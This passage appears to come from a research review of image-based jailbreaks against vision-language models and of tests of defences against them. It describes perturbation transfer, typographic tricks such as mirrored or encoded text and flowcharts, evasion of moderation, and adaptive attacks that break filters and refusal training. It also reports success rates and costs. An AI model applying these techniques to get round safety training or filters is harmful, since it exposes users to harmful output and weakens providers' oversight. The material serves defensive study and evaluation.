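| Picture perturbed by the full method | 60.0% |

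On MiniGPT-4, unperturbed pictures achieved three quarters of the full method's success rate, and the perturbation added the other 15 points. If a benchmark had no picture for a request, Li and colleagues generated one from the request itself, and such a picture may encourage a model to answer. They didn't run the same control on GPT-4o, so we can't tell how much of the 52.3% success rate there came from the perturbation.

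The attack's average over the three commercial models was only 2.9 points higher than the best earlier method's. Li and colleagues used 40 requests for their main comparisons, so each request is worth 2.5 points, and this lead is weak evidence that the attack is better.

The newest models named in the two studies of transferable jailbreaks are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Neither study tested the leading models of autumn 2026.

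### Perturbations that change what a model sees

More recent commercial models are vulnerable to a different kind of transfer. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) perturbed photographs to make models describe a different scene chosen by the attacker. They computed the perturbations on three versions of CLIP at ε = 16/255, without querying the target models. A language model judged whether the target model's descriptions of the perturbed photograph and the chosen scene matched.

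The attack had an average success rate of 77.1% across ten commercial models, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. At half the budget, it averaged 47.7% on six of these models. Attacks other teams presented at conferences in 2025 averaged between 0.6% and 44.0% on the same ten models, so methods improved quickly.

Nie and colleagues also asked models to check pictures for unsafe content. The perturbations cut the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the models. GPT-5.5 was fooled 64% of the time when it answered without reasoning and 70% of the time at a high reasoning setting.

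This attack can get a violent picture past a moderation system because the model classifies it as something harmless, such as a decorated kitchen, but it does not make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The argument by Gupta and colleagues also cannot apply to every perturbed image, since these perturbations enter through the pixels and still work on many models.

One possible explanation for these findings is that models interpret images in largely the same way, partly because they learn the same non-robust features. A perturbation that imitates another scene can therefore mislead many of them. Refusals may depend more on each model's own projector and safety training, so a pattern that stops one model from refusing often has no effect on another. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly.

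### Attacks with readable images

Typographic attacks avoid the problem of transfer because any model that reads English can read the words in the image. The best-known example, FigStep, puts the harmful request into the image as text and asks the model to fill in the details. It needs a new image for each request, whereas UltraBreak uses one image for all requests.

On small open models, FigStep performs about as well as UltraBreak, without the attacker having to compute a perturbation. In Cui and colleagues' SafeBench test, UltraBreak averaged 71.1% on the five models it was not computed on, and FigStep averaged 66.5%. UltraBreak's lead came entirely from LLaVA-1.6, which complied with 80% of requests even without an attack. On the other four models, FigStep averaged 71.2% and UltraBreak 66.7%.

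Readable pictures were also popular in a 2025 competition called ATLAS. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Pushing the Limits of Safety* that 86 teams submitted image-text pairs meant to jailbreak VLMs. In the first phase, the teams attacked two open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, with full access to their weights. The best 20 teams then faced new requests and an additional model that the organisers did not name.

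A common approach was to hide the harmful purpose in a flowchart or another structured diagram. The winning team used such diagrams and reached an average success rate of 93.6% in the second phase, as judged by a language model. The lowest score on the final leaderboard was 17.1%. The winners had scored 66.7% in the first phase, when they put most of their persuasive text into the picture. They concluded that the models understood text less well in pictures than in the prompt, so they moved some of the persuasive text to the prompt.

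### Whether better reading helps the attacker

If models' poor reading limited these attacks, the attacks should work better on models that read well. Better reading would then help the side that alters the image, which is the opposite of what happened with CAPTCHAs.

In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested readable and composite images on five models, using the same 313 harmful requests each time. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini applied a rubric to determine which answers counted as successes.

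| Type of image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request as plain text (FigStep) | 0% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 73% |
| Mirrored text | 81% | 2% | 90% | 96% | 78% |
| Encoded text | 83% | 0% | 41% | 95% | 39% |
| Parts of the request among unrelated pictures | 28% | 32% | 29% | 60% | 84% |
| Invented scene related to the request | 26% | 3% | 24% | 57% | 67% |

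The images clearly contributed to these results, because GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of the requests sent as text alone and none of those sent with a harmless, unrelated picture. Each figure in the table comes from one answer per request, so an attacker who can retry would probably do better.

GPT-4o complied with none of the plain-text requests, although it could certainly read them, since it could decode mirrored text. Its safety training, or some filter around it, must have covered harmful text that was easy to recognise but missed the same text when disguised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both plain and mirrored text. It could evidently read words in images, because it complied about a third of the time when parts of the request were scattered among unrelated pictures.

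These attacks therefore require a model that reads well, but they can still fail against one. A model has to read a request before it can either comply or recognise the request as harmful and refuse. As reading improves, attackers can use more elaborate disguises, and the model's owner has to extend the refusal training to each of them. Song and colleagues found in their puzzle tests that leading models already read ordinary text in pictures almost perfectly, so further progress will matter mainly for disguised text.

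The results for encoded text are harder to interpret. Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.1V complied about half as often with encoded text as with mirrored text, perhaps because they often failed to decode it. But the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, complied with 95% of the encoded requests. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well each model decoded the text, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference in compliance comes from reading ability and how much from willingness to refuse.

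Small details of a picture can matter as much as its general type. When images showed parts of the request among unrelated pictures, attacks on Gemma-3-4B succeeded 60% of the time with one way of rendering the padding and borders and 41% with another. On Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing generated scenes that matched the request with scenes made for other requests lowered the success rate by about 12 points. The other models showed no clear effect. A defence based on one visible feature of these pictures might therefore work on one model and do little for another.

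### Judges, costs and real attackers

Published success rates for the same attack on the same model can differ widely. On GPT-4o, Li and colleagues report a 47.5% success rate for FigStep, while Chen and colleagues report 0%. For the method that uses mirrored or encoded text, they report 34.2% and over 80%, respectively, so the ranking of the two attacks is also reversed. The studies used different requests and judges, and possibly different versions of GPT-4o.

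The choice of judge alone can change an attack's measured success rate considerably. When Li and colleagues had a set of answers to their attack judged again, 77% were successes according to the majority of five people, 65% according to the language model Qwen3, and 68% according to DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, and that its success rates differed from another judge's by up to 18 points. Comparing results with and without the image within one study is therefore much more reliable than comparing results between studies.

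None of these studies gives the price of a successful attack, but computing an image is clearly cheap. UltraBreak's image took just under three hours on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the image costs about $8, and the attacker can reuse it on any number of requests. The text-anchored attack takes about two minutes per picture.

The larger expense in attacking a private model would be finding an image that works, including the failed attempts and any accounts the provider closes. CAPTCHA-solving services publish their prices, but there are no comparable figures for image jailbreaks. Researchers have only success rates from a few models at a few points in time, so it is hard to tell whether attacks on private models are becoming more expensive.

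There is also little evidence about real attackers. Jain and colleagues catalogue 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities in multimodal models, 58 of which involve images or video, but this count measures researchers' interest rather than criminal use. Researchers chose the requests used in the experiments and the competition, and none examined what ordinary users send to a commercial model. People who want forbidden answers may prefer to reword a request or download a model with weak safeguards, since neither requires computing an image.

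## Tests of defences against perturbed images

The owner of a VLM can train its vision encoder to be less sensitive to perturbations and clean each image before the model processes it. They can also filter requests and answers, extend refusal training to more kinds of image, and limit an agent's power to act on what it reads. Several of these defences stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests, but then failed against attacks that other researchers designed to defeat them.

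### Retraining the vision encoder

Many open VLMs use the vision encoder from CLIP, which makes it an efficient target. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that computes gradients through the encoder alone. The attack needs much less memory and time than one on a whole VLM, and it still works on several models.

A shared encoder also means that one defence can protect many models. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained CLIP's encoder to make the following quantity small for each training image $x$:

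$$\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert \phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $z$ is any picture within the perturbation budget of $x$, $\phi$ is the new encoder and $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original one. The method, called FARE, is adversarial training that needs no labels, because the new encoder learns to match the vector that the original encoder computes for the unaltered picture. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that an earlier method, TeCoA, overfitted to the labelled classes of photographs it was trained on. FARE barely changes the encoder's output on ordinary pictures, so a developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest. Training the new encoder took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

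Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM. They tried to make the model output an exact text, such as a web link or advice to sell stocks. They used six texts and tried each on 25 pictures. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded at ε = 2/255. With an encoder trained at 4/255 using a defence called FARE, none succeeded at either 2/255 or 4/255. The defence lowered accuracy on a standard set of questions about unaltered pictures from 74.5% to 68.3%. It was much weaker against an attacker who would accept any wrong answer. Accuracy under that attack was 30.5% at 4/255, compared with zero for the original encoder.

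Two years later, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, doubled the budget to 8/255 and found that most attempts to force an exact text succeeded against FARE again. They got better results from an encoder that others had trained adversarially from the start on a very large collection of pictures and captions. Because this encoder was not trained to match CLIP's output, they trained a new VLM around it. In one version, they also trained the projector and language model on perturbed pictures.

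The table gives average scores on two sets of captions and four sets of questions. The caption score measures how closely a caption matches those that people wrote, and can exceed 100. The attack tries to steer the model away from several correct answers, then uses more precise arithmetic to retry the pictures on which it first failed.

| Encoder and training | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked at 8/255 | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked at 8/255 |
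|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| CLIP retrained with FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder robust from the start | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with the rest of the VLM also trained on perturbed pictures | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Original CLIP, with the rest of the VLM trained on perturbed pictures | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |

This is a large improvement in two years, with only a small loss of ordinary accuracy. But the attack still removes about two in five of the best model's correct answers. The results also depend on the strength of the attack. The FARE model's caption score was 39.0 under a simpler attack with the same budget, compared with 13.0 under the stronger one, so a still stronger attack could lower any robust score further.

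Training the language model could not make up for a fragile encoder, as the last row shows. Pairing a fragile encoder with a robust one did not help much either. In another experiment by Malik and colleagues, a VLM with one robust encoder averaged 53.6 on a mix of caption and question scores under attack at 4/255. Adding the original CLIP as a second encoder lowered the average to 12.7, because the attack could work through CLIP.

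### Robust encoders against jailbreaks

A robust encoder should stop a perturbation from changing what the language model receives, but it cannot make the model refuse requests it would have accepted anyway. In Schlarmann and colleagues' jailbreak test, LLaVA-1.5 complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests before any attack, and with 13 when it had the FARE encoder. Under a perturbation of 16/255, it complied with 24 requests without FARE and 15 with it. FARE therefore kept the model close to its usual behaviour at that strength, which was already to comply with almost a third of the requests. At 64/255, the model complied with 36 requests without FARE and 23 with it.

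Malik and colleagues ran a larger test with about 1,200 prompts meant to draw out abusive text. They counted an answer as toxic if a classifier scored it above 0.5.

| Budget | Original CLIP | CLIP retrained with FARE | Best robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 196 |
| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 252 |
| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 261 |

The largest budget lets every pixel value change by up to half its full range. Such changes are obvious to anyone who sees the image, but this does not matter to a jailbreaker working in private. At that budget, FARE did worse than no defence. The best robust model gave fewer than half as many toxic answers as the undefended one, even though it was trained only on changes of up to 4/255.

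Both tests probably make the defences look stronger than they are, because they used the 2023 attack of Qi and colleagues, which a newer attack has since far outperformed. Schlarmann and colleagues warned that their test might overestimate robustness for this reason. A robust encoder that resists the older attack might not resist the newer one.

### Cleaning or randomising the picture

Retraining an encoder on a very large collection is expensive, so many researchers have looked for ways to protect an existing model. The simplest method is to add random noise to every incoming picture. Because a perturbation depends on precise pixel values, noise disrupts the perturbation more than it obscures the objects in the picture. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, noise raised the original LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, and its scores on unaltered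 pictures fell only slightly.

They then tested an attacker who expected noise and computed a perturbation that worked on average over many noisy copies. The defence still helped, but they report that the benefit does not extend to adaptive attackers with full white-box access, and they recommend noise only where the attacker does not know exactly how the owner processes pictures. They also tried warning the model in the prompt that the picture might be perturbed. Earlier researchers had found that such warnings helped, but against a weaker attack. Under the stronger one, the warnings made little difference to ordinary models.

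Purification adds noise to the incoming picture and then removes it. The noise masks the perturbation, and a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use, reconstructs a clean picture. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that one such method, DiffCAP, brought the number of harmful answers from MiniGPT-4 under perturbations of 16/255 back to roughly the unattacked level. *CoDefend* (2025) trains the diffusion model specifically to remove adversarial perturbations and adds a defensive change to the prompt.

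According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), DiffPure, the best-known purifier for image classifiers, failed once attackers computed gradients through the entire cleaning process. The survey found no published adaptive attack that had broken CoDefend, but this is weak evidence in CoDefend's favour, since DiffPure also looked strong before attackers used those gradients.

Even attackers without access to the defence can get very different results. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed perturbations at 16/255 on an ordinary classifier and tested them on defended ones. The table compares a basic attack with a more advanced one that averages gradients over nearby images.

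| Defence | Errors under the basic attack | Errors under the advanced attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 49.7% |

A designer who ran only the basic attack would choose the denoiser, which did worst of the three under the advanced attack. The figures include mistakes that a classifier would make even on unaltered images, and those mistakes may explain much of the 39.7% for adversarial training.

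Another defence, *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026), leaves the image unchanged. It rewords the user's question, splits it into simpler ones, and combines the answers into one that is consistent. The method needs no training and improved robustness on several VLMs, but the model has to run several times for each question. A harder test would use a perturbation computed to work for many wordings, as universal jailbreak images already do.

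### What a certificate guarantees

Certified smoothing avoids the problem of untried attacks by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can work. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, adapted it to VLMs. The software makes many copies of the picture with different random noise, the VLM answers the same request for each copy, and a second language model labels each answer harmful or harmless. The majority decides the result. If a share $p_A$ of the answers is harmless, and $p_A$ is more than half, no perturbation shorter than

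$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the majority. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and 99% of the answers are harmless. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and the certified radius is 0.58. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can change all of them, so the perturbation can be as long as

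$$\frac{4}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 6.1$$

Changing every value by four levels produces a perturbation more than ten times as long as the certified radius. The certificate covers a change of four levels to about 1,375 values, fewer than 1% of them, or a change of less than half a level to every value. At 16/255, the budget that Nie and colleagues used against commercial models, the perturbation can be 24 units long.

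To certify a radius of 6.1 with the same $p_A$, the owner would need noise with a standard deviation of 2.6, more than two and a half times the whole range from black to white, which would leave no object recognisable. Using more noisy copies would not help enough either. If every answer were harmless, 1,000 copies would certify a radius of about 0.62 at 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 copies about 0.95. Seferis and colleagues' analysis suggests that owners can usually use 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than the tens of thousands in earlier work, but the VLM would still have to run many times for each request.

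The certificate gives no guarantee against perturbations outside the certified radius. Such perturbations may still fail, but attackers can try to beat the noise and voting as they would any uncertified defence.

An attacker can also change the words and the picture together. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a certificate for text and another for images do not add up to a certificate for both. They derived a joint one for filters that detect harmful combinations of harmless-looking words and pictures. They also let the filter raise an alarm when only a small share $\tau$ of the noisy copies look unsafe. For changes to the picture alone, the radius becomes

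$$R=\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right)$$

where $p_A$ is now the share of copies that the filter flags. In the example above, lowering τ from 50% to 10% raises the radius from 0.58 to 0.90. It would also cause more false alarms, and the radius would still be far below 6.1.

### Filters and refusal training under adaptive attack

A filter can use a separate model to check requests before they reach the VLM, or answers before they reach the user. Refusal training changes the VLM itself. The most thorough adaptive tests of both are in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences against text jailbreaks and planted instructions. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the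 time against most of the defences. The table gives five examples.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the prompt | Over 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| PIGuard | Detects planted instructions with a separate classifier | 71% |
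| MELON | Runs an agent again with a different task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Only 2% of attacks on MetaSecAlign had succeeded in a standard test with a fixed set of prompts. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not prepare a model for new ones. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together beat every defence they faced. On a selected subset of the tasks, the participants succeeded every time and an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

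These experiments used text, so they do not directly measure defences against perturbed images, but there is little reason to expect image defences of the same design to do better. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and had to use other kinds of search, whereas PGD works quickly and reliably on images. They also point to a long record of failures in image classification, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences that had appeared at leading conferences. They cite Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020), among others. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the paper by Athalye and colleagues, shows that a defence can make gradients useless to a standard attack without removing the perturbations that fool the model, so a modified attack can still find them.

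Microsoft designed its segmentation-based CAPTCHA to defeat existing programs, but Yan and El Ahmad beat it with a program written for that design. Testing a VLM defence only on old jailbreak images repeats this mistake, because it leaves out attacks designed for that defence.

Refusal training on images has the same weakness. Ying and colleagues report a top score of 97% against the two open models in the first phase of the ATLAS competition, although both had been through safety training. Similarly, GPT-4o refused plain text but not mirrored text.

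A filter on the answer can work from the VLM's text alone, so a perturbation has no direct effect on it, as it could on a filter that reads the picture. The attacker would have to beat two different models with one request, by making the VLM write a harmful answer in a form that the filter misses. This is possible, since classifiers of harmful text also have adversarial examples, as Nasr and colleagues point out. Neither kind of filter helps when an attacker runs a downloaded model, because the attacker can remove the filter.

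### Limits on what an agent may do

The owner can also assume that some pictures will mislead the model, and limit the harm this can cause. Delattre and colleagues mention capability-based control, in which software outside the model decides which data an agent may use for which actions. A simpler limit is to require the user's approval before an agent sends an email. Both work the same way whether the picture contains readable instructions or a computed perturbation.

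Such limits protect against an outsider who plants an image. They do not stop a user who wants a forbidden answer, because the model needs no special permission to write it. They also cannot correct a false description, so if a perturbation makes an agent misread the total on an invoice, the user may approve the wrong payment.

A developer's published success rate for planted instructions, such as the figures given earlier for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, is therefore weak evidence of how often perturbations with no readable words succeed. To allow a comparison, a developer would have to report the success rates of the two attacks separately, along with the budget and whether the testers used the model's own gradients.

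### Have attacks become more expensive?

Layered defences, hidden weights and monitoring could plausibly make attacks permanently harder. Suppose a perturbed image makes a VLM comply on 30% of tries, and an output filter misses 20% of the harmful answers. If the two failures are independent, the attacker succeeds on 6% of tries and needs about 11 tries for an even chance of success. Each failed try also gives the provider a chance to notice the attack and close the account.

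Secrecy seems to help too. MELON stopped about a quarter of attacks from opponents who did not know how it worked, but only 5% from those who did. In the ATLAS competition, the team that led the first phase fell from 97% to 66% in the second, when the organisers added a hidden model and harder requests, but the eventual winner improved between phases. Hidden weights have not kept researchers from looking for attacks. Of the 65 studies surveyed by Jain and colleagues, 36 assume no access to the model's weights and 16 assume full access. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (2025) reports that an image computed on one open model succeeded 44.3% of the time on nine others, some of them commercial.

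The opposing view is that no defence of a model's perception has survived a determined adaptive attack, and that the current ones will fail in the same way. DiffPure, random noise and all 12 text defences fit this pattern. Adding layers may help less than one would expect from the 6% figure, because an attacker can search for an input that gets past every layer at once. Nasr and colleagues did this successfully against several detectors combined.

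However, adversarial training is a partial exception. Nasr and colleagues accept that it gives meaningful robustness against the kinds of perturbation it covers, provided that the trainer computes new ones throughout training. When the attacker had the model's weights, Malik and colleagues' best model still answered 30% of questions correctly, while the original answered none. The model is far from secure, but nobody has reduced its accuracy to zero at that budget.

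The high success rates in *The Attacker Moves Second* also don't show how much effort it takes to beat each defence. Nasr and colleagues gave themselves ample computing power and tested only whether each defence could fail. A defence that failed 95% of the time against them could still take more effort or computing power to beat than most attackers can manage.

Repeated attacks on the same product would provide better evidence, if researchers recorded the computing time, queries, accounts and expert hours needed for each success. The case for layered defences would be much stronger if these amounts kept rising through several rounds of defence and attack, and much weaker if each new defence raised them for only a few weeks. A developer could measure how much it helps to keep the weights secret by giving them to one team and only ordinary access to another, then repeating the comparison as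 transfer methods improve.

The most informative test of a robust encoder would use the newest jailbreak methods with no limit on the perturbation. If a model with this encoder complied with harmful requests about as often as an undefended one, the encoder would protect users from subtly altered pictures but do little against people who jailbreak the model themselves.
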